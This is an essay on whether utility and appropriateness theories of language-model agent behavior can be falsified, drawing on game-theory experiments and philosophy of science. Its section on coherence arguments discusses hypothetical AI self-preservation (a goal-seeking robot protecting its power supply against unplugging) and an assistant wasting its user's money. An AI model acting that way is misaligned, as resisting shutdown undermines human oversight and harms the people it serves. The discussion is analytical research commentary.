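# Can utility-based and appropriateness-based explanations of agent behavior be proved wrong?

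## Two ways to explain a choice, and what makes an explanation testable

Social scientists commonly explain an action in one of two ways. In a utility-based explanation, the agent ranks the possible outcomes of its actions and takes the action with the best prospects. In an appropriateness-based explanation, the agent recognizes the kind of situation it is in and its own role there, then does what a community would judge fitting for someone in that role. Researchers developed both kinds of explanation for people and now apply them to language-model agents, programs in which a model trained on text decides what to do. Both face the objection that a determined defender can fit them to any possible behavior, in which case they can't predict what an agent will do.

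For example, suppose a language-model agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each of the two players chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice, and they score points as follows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 each | agent 0, other 5 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 5, other 0 | 1 each |

A researcher describes the game as a business deal, and the agent defects. She then describes it as sharing between friends, with the same actions and points, and the agent cooperates. She has changed only the frame, which is the wording or story she uses to present the choice.

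Real models have behaved much like this. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, ran 300 trials for each combination of game and framing. GPT-4 mostly defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the prompt described a meeting between two chief executives, and cooperated when it described a chat between two friends.

An agent that cares only about its own points should defect in both frames. Defecting earns it 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Game theorists therefore say that defection *dominates*. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

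Both accounts can explain the agent's switch, though. A utility theorist can suppose that the agent ignores a business partner's points but values a friend's as much as its own. Cooperating with a friend is then worth more than defecting, whether the friend cooperates (6 against 5) or defects (5 against 2). An appropriateness theorist can answer that executives look after their firms, while friends share. If the agent had done the opposite, the utility theorist could have said that it valued a client's goodwill, and the appropriateness theorist that professionals honor deals while friends enjoy beating each other at games. *Rationalizing* choices means finding a utility function or a norm that fits them after they have been made.

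### Consequences and appropriateness

A preference is a ranking in which the agent likes one of two options better or likes them equally. A utility function expresses the ranking in numbers, so that the agent chooses the available option with the highest number (or, in looser versions, chooses higher numbers more often). When the agent does not know what its action will lead to, the standard theory uses expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If the agent's utility equals its own points and it thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, defecting has an expected utility of 3 and cooperating has one of 1.5.

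Utility need not equal points or money. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, discusses a choice between $10 for certain and a 2 percent chance of $1,000. The gamble is worth $20 on average, yet some people take the $10. They fail to maximize expected money, but they may well maximize expected utility. If utility is the square root of money, the sure $10 has an expected utility of about 3.2 and the gamble about 0.6. Hodgson therefore separates payoff maximization, in which people pursue the largest explicit reward, from utility maximization, in which what they maximize is unobserved. Much of the argument about whether people are "rational" comes from confusing the two.

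The contrast with appropriateness owes its usual form to the organization theorists March and Olsen (1998), in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*. Under a *logic of expected consequences*, actors compare alternatives by their likely effects on personal or collective objectives, knowing that others do the same. Under a *logic of appropriateness*, they match the obligations of an identity to the situation at hand. People follow such rules, in the words of Olsen and March, in *The logic of appropriateness*, because they see them as "natural, rightful, expected, and legitimate". Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, write each logic as a sequence of questions that an agent in effect answers before acting:

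| Rationality | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| What are my options? | What kind of situation is this? |
| What would follow from each? | What kind of person am I? |
| Which has the highest expected value? | What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? |

In the running example, an agent following the left column would list two actions, look up the points and defect in either frame, unless the value depended on something besides its own points. An agent following the right column answers the opening question differently when the frame changes.

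Evidence of calculation or rule-following does not favor either logic, because each can account for both. March and Olsen observe that proponents of the logic of consequences regard rules as ways to save the effort of negotiating, while proponents of the logic of appropriateness regard calculation as one more rule, suited to certain identities and occasions. Leibo and colleagues take the second view outright. In their theory, an agent calculates where it has learned that calculating is appropriate. Either logic can therefore explain an executive who defects after careful arithmetic.

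March and Olsen nevertheless keep the two logics separate, partly because they suggest different ways of changing behavior. Someone who believes in the logic of consequences changes the incentives, while someone who believes in the logic of appropriateness offers the actor another reading of itself and its situation. They also record a suggestion that the clearer logic dominates, so consequences should dominate when payoffs are precise and identities are vague, and appropriateness should dominate in the reverse case.

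Some results on language models appear to fit this pattern. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that presents safety risks as games, adding explicit payoffs to realistic stories raised the share of Nash equilibrium choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the related game of Chicken by 7.7 percentage points, averaged over 14 models. When the models saw 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas as bare payoffs with no story, the vast majority chose the equilibrium. These results are suggestive, but nobody had specified in advance how clear a payoff or an identity must be to determine the choice, so a looser reading of "clear" could also have explained the opposite result.

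### Risky predictions

The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science around this worry. Popper (1957) recalled in *Science* that in 1919 he described a child's case to Alfred Adler, a Viennese psychologist who traced conduct to feelings of inferiority. The case did not strike Popper as Adlerian, but Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience".

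Popper gave the example of two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. According to Adler's theory, both men felt inferior and needed to prove something, the murderer that he dared to commit a crime and the rescuer that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any human behavior that the theory couldn't explain. Its admirers saw this as its great strength, but he came to see it as its weakness.

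He contrasted it with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so that stars near the sun should appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Eddington's expedition checked for this shift and could have found none. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it results from a *risky prediction*, a claim made before the data are in that many possible results would contradict. He thought a good theory rules out some observations, and the more the better. These observations make up the theory's *empirical content*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he also insisted that investigators agree beforehand on which observations would refute the theory.

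By this standard, the explanations of the agent's two choices have no empirical content so far. A researcher can fix this by committing to a specific claim before running anything. If she claims that the agent maximizes its own points in every frame, she predicts that it won't cooperate in either one, and the agent's cooperation in the friends frame proves her wrong. The claim that the agent gives the other player's points the same weight in every frame is weaker but could still fail.

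### Auxiliary assumptions, frameworks and models

Deriving a prediction from a theory usually requires extra premises, called *auxiliary assumptions*. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that when a prediction fails, the experimenter learns that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which.

Beliefs about other people are the most common such premise in games. Suppose an economist fixes the agent's utility, in every frame, at its own points plus half the other player's. Against a cooperator, defecting is now worth 5 and cooperating 4.5; against a defector, cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting 1.5. The agent should therefore cooperate if it puts the chance of the other player cooperating below two thirds, and defect if it puts that chance higher. So this fixed utility function fits both choices in the running example, provided that the agent thinks its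 friend *less* likely to cooperate than its business partner. That would be a strange belief, and a researcher can ask the agent about it. If the agent reports more trust in the friend, the utility function and the reported beliefs cannot both be right, though the economist may still doubt the report.

The same thing happens with experiments already run. Classical game theory predicts that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number will leave play unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested this on five commercial language models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, at ten payoff scales and in five languages, and found that cooperation changed substantially. The prediction was risky, and it failed. Strictly, the result counts against the prediction combined with the premise that the models' utility rises in proportion to the points shown.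 A defender of the theory can drop that premise, but must then give another account of how utility grows with points, which the next experiment can test.

The experiment also challenges appropriateness-based explanations. At the smallest scales, where no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more under a selfish persona than under a cooperative one. Anyone who assumed that a selfish role calls for less cooperation would have predicted the reverse. Here too, a defender can blame an auxiliary assumption by arguing that the instruction failed to give the model its role.

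Popper knew that scientists do not, and should not, drop a theory at the first contrary observation, since the observation may itself be mistaken. He objected to repairs made only to save the theory. Imre Lakatos developed this distinction between repairs into what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls a radical revision of Popper's criterion. Lakatos held that scientists work in research programmes. PhilPapers' *research programs* describes a programme as a series of theories that share a *hard core*, which its members do not modify, and a *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses, which they do. Lakatos judged a programme by whether changes to the belt led to new predictions that came true or merely patched up old failures.

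We can call the hard core a *framework* and each filled-in version of it a *model*. "The agent maximizes some utility function" is a framework, and no single result refutes it. "The agent maximizes its own points plus half the other player's, in every frame, given the beliefs it reports" is a model, and a handful of games could refute it. "The agent does what is appropriate" is also a framework. It becomes a model if a panel rates each action in each frame beforehand and the theorist commits to predicting that the agent will take the higher-rated one.

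The economist Gary Becker claimed that utility theory makes many testable predictions. Hodgson objects that every one of them depends on assumptions beyond the theory's core axioms. He is right about the dependence, but the objection is weaker on Lakatos's account, because frameworks in physics need added premises too. A harder question for Becker is whether the maximizing core contributes anything to the predictions, or whether the added assumptions would yield them alone.

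### False, untestable, or silent about the cause

Critics of both accounts tend to conflate complaints that call for different remedies. Two simple games help separate these complaints. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money between herself and another player, who has no say in the split.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. Both receive the proposed shares if he accepts and nothing if he rejects.

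Payoff maximization predicts that a dictator will keep everything, a responder will accept any positive offer, and a proposer who foresees this will offer the minimum. In the cross-cultural studies by Joseph Henrich and colleagues that Hodgson cites, people rarely play the ultimatum game this way, and patterns of play vary between cultures. Payoff maximization is therefore false as a general description of people. Some economists still defend it as an approximation for large stakes and experienced players, a claim that experiments can test.

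The objection to utility maximization is different. Nobody observes utility directly, so a defender of the theory can always propose a preference that fits the choice. A responder who turns down a low offer, for example, may dislike unfair treatment more than he likes the money. Hodgson calls the theory unfalsifiable but denies that it is a tautology. A triangle has three sides by definition, whereas the claim that people maximize utility could be false, even though no evidence could show that it is. An untestable theory can therefore still be true. Limiting what its defenders may assume will help make it testable, but collecting more data of the same sort will not.

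A theory can also pass its tests without identifying the cause. In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) built the running example's payoffs into thousands of short stories and gave them to three language models. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72 percent of the time and with enemies 44 percent. A simple classifier, given only the topic, the relationship, whether the world was real or imaginary and the order of the options, predicted each model's choices with 70 to 74 percent accuracy. The behavior was fairly predictable, but Robinson and Burden say their analysis did not reveal why the context mattered. The models may have given weight to an ally's welfare or followed a norm about allies. They may also have inferred different stakes from the stories, which described the payoffs in words without stating the numbers. For GPT-4o, swapping the labels A and B changed the decision in 21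 percent of cases, an effect with no obvious connection to either utility or appropriateness.

Matching a single human result can mislead in the same way. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that none of the language models it tested matched human giving in the dictator game or cooperated at a rate within the 0.20 to 0.50 range found in human studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A simple learning algorithm did fall within that range, at 0.42. But in a public-goods game, where people typically contribute less to a common pot as the rounds go by, the same algorithm's contributions barely declined. A different model, which assumes that players contribute when others do, reproduced the human decline. The learning algorithm would have seemed a decent theory of human cooperation if it had been tested only on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

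Asking the agent for its reasons does not show which explanation is right either. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 why it cooperated with a friend, it wrote that the value of the friendship would outweigh a loss of points, even in a one-time game. A utility theorist can count the friendship as another valued outcome, and an appropriateness theorist can say the answer accurately describes how friends behave. The answer also does not show what produced the choices in the main experiment, because Lorè and Heydari told the models there to give only an action. They asked for reasons in just a few separate instances.

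## Why some utility function fits any record of choices

A utility theorist could count GPT-4's friendship as a valued outcome because utility theory puts no limit on what an agent may value. That freedom leads to a stronger result than the improvised stories about executives and friends. For every possible record of choices, however odd, a theorist can write down a utility function that the choices maximize exactly. The argument that this leaves utility theory empty has five steps:

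1. An agent maximizes utility if some utility function gives its actual choices the highest available numbers.
2. The function may depend on anything that distinguishes one choice from another, including the wording of the prompt, everything that happened earlier and the action itself.
3. Given that freedom, a suitable function exists for every possible record of choices.
4. Every agent therefore maximizes utility, whatever it does.
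5. A claim that holds whatever the agent does rules out no observation, so it has no empirical content.

The third step is a mathematical claim that is easy to prove, so anyone who wants utility theory to predict something has to reject the first or second step.

### Copying the function from the behavior

Rohin Shah gives the most direct proof in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, an essay on whether intelligent machines must have goals. He starts with the agent's *policy*, a rule that gives its action after every possible *history* (everything it has observed and done so far). His utility function assigns 1 to the action the policy takes after each history and 0 to every other action. An agent that follows the policy scores 1, the maximum, at every step, so no other policy does better.

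Consider a robot that only twitches. A loose wire jerks its arm to the left, to the left again and then to the right. Shah's method produces this utility function:

| History so far | Jerk left | Jerk right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 0 |
| Left | 1 | 0 |
| Left, left | 0 | 1 |

The robot scores 3, the most any agent could score in three steps, so it maximizes utility. If the wire had jerked the arm to the right every time, the theorist would have put the 1s elsewhere. A theorist who has only a record of what happened, not the whole policy, can use an even simpler function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that the agent could rate the history that occurred above every other.

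The construction needs a small change when an agent's actions can end the run. Suppose the third jerk breaks the robot, but resting at that step would let it run for ten steps. Following the wire throughout scores 3, while resting once and otherwise following the wire scores 9, so the robot no longer maximizes the function by following the wire. The theorist can fix this by giving 0 to every step from the first departure from the policy onward, which lowers the score for resting from 9 to 2.

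By contrast, a robot that *wants* to twitch as often as possible has a utility equal to the number of twitches it makes, so if it understands its situation, it should protect its power supply. A researcher can test that by reaching for the plug. The robot with the loose wire lets her pull the plug, and a utility function copied from that robot's behavior gives that inaction a 1 as well.

The same method handles the Prisoner's Dilemma from the running example. After the business prompt, defecting gets a utility of 1 and cooperating gets 0, and after the friends prompt the numbers are reversed. The theorist no longer needs to explain how much the agent values a friend's points, because the function doesn't include points. But if the researcher now presents the game as a contest between rival teams, the theorist can't use the function to predict what the agent will do, because he has to know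 the agent's choice before he can assign the utilities.

### A reward of zero

Computer scientists face the same difficulty when they want a machine to learn what someone values from her behavior. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes behavior and looks for a reward, a number attached to each state or action, that the behavior would maximize. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere always fits, because every policy then earns the same total and whatever the person did was optimal.

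If jerking left, jerking right and resting all have zero utility for the twitching robot, it maximizes its utility whatever it does. Likewise, an agent with zero utility for every outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma still maximizes its utility when it defects in one frame and cooperates in the other.

Shah's function makes the observed behavior score higher than every alternative, but it has to refer to the agent's history to do so. The zero reward ignores history and fits any behavior because all options tie. Banning history-dependent functions therefore doesn't exclude the zero reward. Requiring the observed behavior to beat the alternatives by a clear margin does exclude it, but doesn't exclude Shah's function, which gives the observed action 1 and every alternative 0 at each choice. A program that watches a driver stop at red lights needs both kinds of restriction before it can conclude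 that she cares about safety.

### Reading utilities off a language model

Language models seem to offer something better than a function invented after the fact, because they compute numbers for their options before they choose. A model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. After processing the prompt it assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or *logit*, and then draws the next token at random in a way that favors high scores. The softmax choice rule turns the scores into probabilities. If uᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

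P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The *temperature* τ is a positive number that controls how random the draw is. When τ is close to zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score, and when τ is very high, it picks all tokens about equally often.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this rule is exactly a *random utility model*, which economists have long used to analyze human choices. In such a model, the chooser adds a random shock to the utility of each option and takes the option with the highest total:

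Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

The shocks εᵢ are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the chance that a shock falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

The proof works out how often token i has the highest total. It does so if every other token j draws a shock smaller than εᵢ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ. Suppose that i's own shock equals x. Because the shocks are independent, the chance that all the other tokens fall short is a product with one factor for each j other than i:

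∏ exp(−exp(−x) · exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ))

The next step is to average this product over the possible values of x, which have density exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x)). The second part of the density is just the factor that the product lacks for i itself. If K stands for the sum of exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ) over all tokens, including i, the average is

P(i) = ∫ exp(−x) · exp(−K · exp(−x)) dx

with x running over all real numbers. Substituting t = exp(−x) turns this into the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(uᵢ/τ) gives the softmax rule.

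None of these steps uses any fact about the prompt, the model's training or the meaning of the tokens. The theorem also holds for an untrained model with random weights that writes gibberish, and for any other list of options with positive probabilities. If each option's utility is τ times the natural logarithm of its probability, the softmax rule at temperature τ returns the probabilities exactly. For a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, the utilities at a temperature of 1 are about −0.36 for heads and −1.20 for tails.

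The theorem applies to both of the agent's choices in the running example. Suppose the language model must answer with one letter, C or D, at a temperature of 1, and gives other tokens negligible probability. If D scores 2 points higher than C after the business prompt, the model defects about 88 percent of the time. If C scores 2 points higher after the friends prompt, it defects about 12 percent of the time. A separate random utility model fits the choices after each prompt exactly, and the two utility models rank the actions in opposite orders.

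Buchanan and Foster describe the conditions for a stable preference as restrictions to impose and check, "not mechanical consequences of the architecture." Within a single prompt, some consistency is automatic because scores are real numbers. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C. But a model could still prefer A to B in one prompt, B to C in another and C to A in a third.

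Scores can't be compared directly across prompts, because adding 10 to every score in a prompt leaves all its probabilities unchanged. A score of 5 in one prompt and 2 in another therefore doesn't mean that the first option has higher utility for the model. To link prompts, Buchanan and Foster assume that each score equals an underlying utility multiplied by a constant shared by all prompts, plus a shift that may differ between prompts. They then test whether choices between investments are consistent with a stable utility, with mixed results.

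The theorem does have a practical use. An economist who studies people has to infer their utilities from their choices, using an assumption about the shocks. With a model whose internals she can inspect, she can read the scores directly. But the scores measure only how strongly the model tends to give one answer over another in a particular prompt. To find out whether that tendency reflects a preference for what the answers stand for, she has to change the prompt.

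### Payoffs, inconsistency and hidden desires

A defender could reply that economists do not in practice use functions like Shah's. They often start from payoffs, which anyone can see. Maximizing payoffs and maximizing utility are still separate claims, as Hodgson insists. But he also discusses rules that the experimental economist Vernon Smith proposed for making a player's own money dominate her decision, such as paying large and obvious rewards and restricting communication between players. If the rules work, a test of payoff maximization is also a test of utility maximization. Smith admitted that the rules cannot guarantee this, because nobody observes preferences directly.

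Another defense relies on consistency rather than payoffs. The economist Herbert Gintis treats people as rational if their choices are consistent, whether or not they care about money. Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X would then seem to refute the theory, since no assignment of numbers to the three options can match those preferences.

Hodgson answers that the three comparisons happened at different times or under slightly different conditions, so a defender can say that the Z in the second comparison was not quite the same option as the Z in the third. The person then prefers X to Y, Y to Z1 and Z2 to X, which is no longer a circle. A diner who orders steak one day and fish the next may have seen a report about mad cow disease in between. Hodgson writes the general case as U = f(X, E), where X is what the person consumes and E is everything about the surroundings. Because E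 is never exactly the same twice, a change in E can always account for a reversal, even if f never changes.

He is right about a theory that leaves E unspecified, but surroundings change in other sciences too. A physicist who weighs a stone on Monday and again on Tuesday also does so under different conditions. If the readings differ, she doesn't conclude that the stone's weight depends on the day, because she assumed beforehand that it doesn't. An economist can make a similar assumption by listing the parts of E that matter to the diner, such as price, hunger and news about food safety. If none of these changes and the diner strictly prefers steak on Monday and fish on Tuesday, the economist's theory is wrong. The economist might be mistaken about which parts matter, but evidence can reveal that mistake.

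The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, considers the proposal that people maximize the satisfaction of their desires, and argues that including unconscious desires does not save it from vacuity. Someone who repeatedly ruins her own career does not seem to be satisfying any desire she is aware of. The theorist can say that she has an unconscious desire, perhaps for punishment, that outweighs her desire for a career. Piper's reason is that theorists have no firm rules about when they may invoke unconscious desires or what those desires must be, so they can find one for any self-destructive act. Adler's explanation of the drowner and the rescuer had the same fault.

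Piper then raises the possibility that hidden mental states are to blame. A theorist can remove them by defining utility by behavior alone, so that saying someone prefers steak means only that she chooses it, which everyone can observe. The philosopher and economist Amartya Sen, whom Hodgson cites, considered this circular, because the theorist explains behavior by preferences and defines preferences only by behavior. Shah's utility function has the same circularity. It is a table that contains no mental states, and it still fits any record of choices. Removing mental states does not help unless the theorist also limits how preferences may vary from one choice to the next.

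### Whether coherence brings goals with it

Shah built his function to answer a particular argument about advanced AI. Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea, cocoa to coffee and tea to cocoa, strongly enough to pay a cent for each swap. If it starts with tea, a trader can swap it to coffee, then cocoa, then back to tea, leaving it three cents poorer with the drink it started with. According to *coherence arguments*, which generalize from such cases, an agent that does not maximize expected utility will sometimes do worse by its own standards than it could have done. A highly capable agent should avoid such losses. Some researchers inferred that it will therefore pursue goals single-mindedly, which makes it dangerous.

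Shah accepts that we should expect such an agent to look like a utility maximizer, but denies that this implies it has goals, because the twitching robot looks like one too. If utility can cover whole histories, the trader's circle also doesn't show that the tea drinker was exploited, since the tea drinker may have wanted the swaps themselves. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay for the research project AI Impacts, gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveler ends up where she started with less money, but the airline has not exploited her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris.

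Two replies try to restore the link between utility and goals. Ronny Fernandez grants that Shah's argument is technically sound, but asks when it is a good idea to treat something as a utility maximizer. A program could predict the twitching robot by printing "it twitches" again and again. A program that modeled the whole world, worked out the consequences of each possible twitch and picked the one with the highest utility would be longer and no more accurate. But an observer usually predicts a chess program's next move better by asking which move helps it win than by tracing its code by hand. Fernandez proposes that a system seems goal-directed to someone when their best way to predict it is to treat it as a utility maximizer.

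This works only if the observer can describe the goal without listing the behavior. "Checkmate the opponent" qualifies because it applies to positions that the program has never encountered. The robot's goal, by contrast, only lists its twitches. Fernandez's criterion has content because it excludes utilities that merely copy the behavior. He acknowledges that it also makes goal-directedness depend partly on the observer. For example, someone who knows nothing about computers may predict her laptop best by imagining that it wants things.

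Grace objects instead that coherence can make some behavior more likely even if it makes none impossible. She also argues that an agent isn't coherent just because an outsider can describe it that way, since coherence depends on what the agent actually prefers and believes. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the time together, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are still, but the second couple will probably settle the argument and drive off.

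In another of her examples, an assistant program spends its user's money on a gym membership through a series of choices that leave the user paying for nothing. An outsider could suppose that the program wanted exactly that series of choices. But if it actually prefers its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these differently from one comparison to the next, it has a reason to change its policy. Its behavior will change if it can notice the conflict and correct it.

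Grace's argument assumes that an agent has preferences inside it that are more than a summary of its behavior, and that they concern things such as money and memberships. If the robot really wanted that exact sequence of twitches, nothing would push it to change. Grace says that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a creature without anything like preferences. She doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. She calls it "my guess" that the pressure also favors goals, and agrees that an agent could in principle be coherent without seeming to have goals. Shah was arguing only against inferring goals from intelligence alone, and he treated whether people are likely to build machines with goals as a separate question.

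Their disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks. Grace's claim could fail a test if a researcher could measure an agent's inner preferences separately from the choices they are supposed to explain. Logits alone don't provide that separate measurement, because the logits for a single choice are the choice probabilities in another form, apart from a constant and the temperature.

Training offers another reason to expect goals. If developers reward a system for the results it achieves some time later, training will tend to remove habits that waste effort by going in circles. This makes it plausible that the system's choices will depend on outcomes, but the argument relies on a premise about how people build such systems, which does not follow from any coherence theorem.

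### What the function may depend on

Both replies to Shah rule out some behavior by limiting what an agent can care about, and a theorist can also impose such a limit openly. Suppose that the twitching robot's utility may depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, and that each jerk returns the arm to where it was but uses some battery charge. The theorist can no longer give a jerk its own utility. He can still assign zero reward to every state, which makes jerking and resting equally good. But if he also claims that more charge is always better, every needless jerk is evidence against his explanation.

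Shah observes that utilities over momentary states leave out things that matter to us. A visit to Paris is one example, since someone who has flown there and back may be in nearly the same state as someone who stayed at home. A theorist of human choice will therefore want the utility function to depend on some of the past, but it need not depend on all of it. Saying that a traveler values having visited Paris restricts her choices across many airlines, prices and dates, while any choices at all would fit the claim that she values whatever sequence of trips she takes.

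In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the natural restriction is to let utility depend only on how many points each player ends up with. The business-partner and friend frames offer the same four outcomes, so if the agent's belief about the other player doesn't change between them, the expected utilities of cooperating and defecting are the same in both. No utility function of this kind, even one that values the other player's points, can then fit an agent that strictly prefers to defect with the business partner and to cooperate with the friend. But if utility can vary freely with the prompt or the whole history, some function fits any choices the agent makes, so those choices cannot prove utility theory wrong.

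## Why any choice can be called appropriate

An appropriateness theorist does not need a utility function, but she does have to decide what kind of situation the agent was in and what role it was playing. If she decides this after seeing the choice, she has about as much freedom as Shah had with his table of 1s and 0s. This freedom is easiest to see in a theory that spells out every step from a situation to an action. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues published such a theory in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), and Leibo and colleagues restated it more briefly in 2026. They assume that each person has something like a language model in the brain, and acts by predicting what someone like her would do next and then doing it.

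### From observation to action

The model treats everything an actor perceives, remembers, thinks and does as text. An action comes about in five steps:

1. The actor receives an observation, which starts off its *global workspace*, a scratchpad that it builds afresh each time.
2. It searches its memory. A *framing function*, which is a template for turning the contents of the workspace into text, writes a query, and the memory most similar to the query enters the workspace.
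3. It may put questions to itself, such as "What kind of situation is this?" Another framing function turns the workspace and the question into a prompt. The *pattern-completion network*, which works like a language model, continues the prompt, and its answer joins the workspace.
4. A last framing function asks what the actor does next, and the network's answer is the action.
5. The actor stores the whole episode in memory, where it can affect later choices.

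If o is the observation and z₁ to z_K are the items that steps 2 and 3 added to the workspace, the action a is a random draw:

a ~ p( · | φ(o, z₁, …, z_K))

Here φ is the framing function that produces the final prompt, and p gives the probability of each continuation. The formula contains no reward or utility. A goal or a taste is another piece of text that makes some continuations more likely than others.

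In the standard example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on the table. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the network probably has her eat the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her a few minutes ago to save the apple for him, the network will probably have her eat the banana instead. Remembering a ban on eating apples would also make her less likely to eat the apple, perhaps even more so than Bob's request, and she would recall the ban whenever she came across an apple. An extra question can also change her choice. If Alice first asks herself how long it is until her next meal and answers that there is a feast in an hour, she may eat nothing. If a plate replaces the banana, Alice won't eat the plate, even without a relevant memory, because the network learned about plates in training.

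But if Alice eats the apple despite Bob's request, an analyst can say that the request did not come to mind. If she eats neither fruit, the analyst can say that she was thinking about the feast. The theory allows both explanations, but neither lets us predict what Alice will do tomorrow.

### What the analyst can choose late

The analyst has at least five things to choose: which situation it was, which of the agent's identities was active, which memory it retrieved, which norm applied and whose community counts. Here is the running example's Prisoner's Dilemma with the business prompt, where the agent defected:

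| The analyst's choice | Defecting is appropriate if | Cooperating is appropriate if |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | the deal is a contest for market share | the deal opens a long partnership |
| Identity | the agent is mainly an executive | the agent is mainly a helpful assistant |
| Memory | it recalled a partner who cheated | it recalled a venture that paid off |
| Norm | firms should compete hard | business people keep their word |
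| Community | traders are the judges | family firms in a small town are the judges |

Any single row is enough to make either action fit. Defection in the friends prompt would have been no harder to explain. The analyst could have called the occasion a games night, described the agent as a keen competitor, or said it remembered this friend cheating last time. She could also have cited a norm against going easy on friends, or chosen a circle of poker players as the judges.

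Leibo and colleagues use this freedom openly in their examples. They imagine a driver on a road where the speed limit is 65 miles per hour but most people think 75 is fine. She drives at 65 on a day when her identity as a law-abiding citizen dominates and at 75 on a day when she feels rushed. This account rules out 40 only until someone thinks of an identity that suits it, such as a mourner in a funeral procession. The choice of community is just as flexible. Friends may come to treat insults as jokes, so a remark can be appropriate among them but inappropriate to society at large.

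The theory can also explain preferences that run in a circle, which a utility theorist can explain only by splitting one option into two. Leibo and colleagues describe someone choosing a vacation. Her health-conscious side prefers the beach to the mountains, her adventurous side prefers the mountains to a foreign city, and her intellectual side prefers the city to the beach. Which side decides depends on which two options she is comparing. People may well choose like this, and a theory of people should allow for it. But this means that circular preferences don't count as evidence against the theory, even though they would refute a utility theorist who had fixed the options beforehand.

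An analyst can copy Shah's trick exactly. If she gives the agent one memory, "Someone like me defects against business partners and cooperates with friends," any network that can follow a plain instruction will reproduce the record. For the twitching robot, the memory would be "A robot like me jerks left, left and then right." Like Shah's table, such a memory can be written to fit any record, but it predicts nothing about a new frame.

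Leibo and colleagues consider both their theory and reward-based theories "general enough to account for all the facts" and argue for theirs on grounds of simplicity. In comments on the forum LessWrong, Leibo adds that theories can be judged only by whether they are useful. He also concedes that it isn't clear how their theory could model some real effects, such as that of fetal alcohol syndrome on emotional regulation. Observing such an effect still doesn't refute the theory, because being unable to model an effect is different from predicting that it doesn't occur.

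### Inferring the norm from the behavior

Of the five choices, the norm can make an explanation circular especially easily. Suppose we say that an agent cooperated with its friend because there is a norm that friends share, and our only evidence for the norm is that agents cooperate with their friends. The norm is then only another name for the behavior. This fault is much older than language models. Sen found it in explanations of choices by preferences that are themselves defined by choices.

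Observing more behavior doesn't show whether agents are following a norm. Nearly everyone avoids picking up hot coals, but Leibo and colleagues attribute this to pain rather than to other people's disapproval. If every agent in an experiment defects after the business prompt, they may be following a norm, trying to get points, or favoring whichever option comes first.

If we ask people for their reasons, this theory gives unusual grounds for distrusting the answers, because its proponents hold that people often make up their reasons afterward. They cite split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the connections between the two halves of the brain. When the right half starts an action, the left half, which controls speech, confidently invents a reason for it. They also cite a study of a Jain ritual in which worshippers place a flower on an idol. Some said they did it to become pure like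 a flower, some said the scent made worship more pleasant, and others said it meant nothing and was just what Jains do.

This is a small problem for Leibo and colleagues, who support their account with the testimony of Hadza bow makers in Tanzania, most of whom justified their designs with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". The same study found that expert makers did not understand some of the trade-offs in designing a bow. This finding is better evidence, because what the makers know about bows is separate from both the bows they make and the reasons they give. It counts against the idea that they work out the best design from an accurate model of how bows behave, but it does not show that they follow a norm rather than habit or simple imitation.

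### Norms as patterns of sanctioning

The theory escapes this circularity by defining norms in terms of how people react to behavior. A *sanction* is an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval, from a smile or gossip to a prison sentence. A *convention* is a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent, such as English speakers answering the phone with "hello". A behavior is *normative* if a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it, or discourages the alternative, across a large group of people who are mostly strangers.

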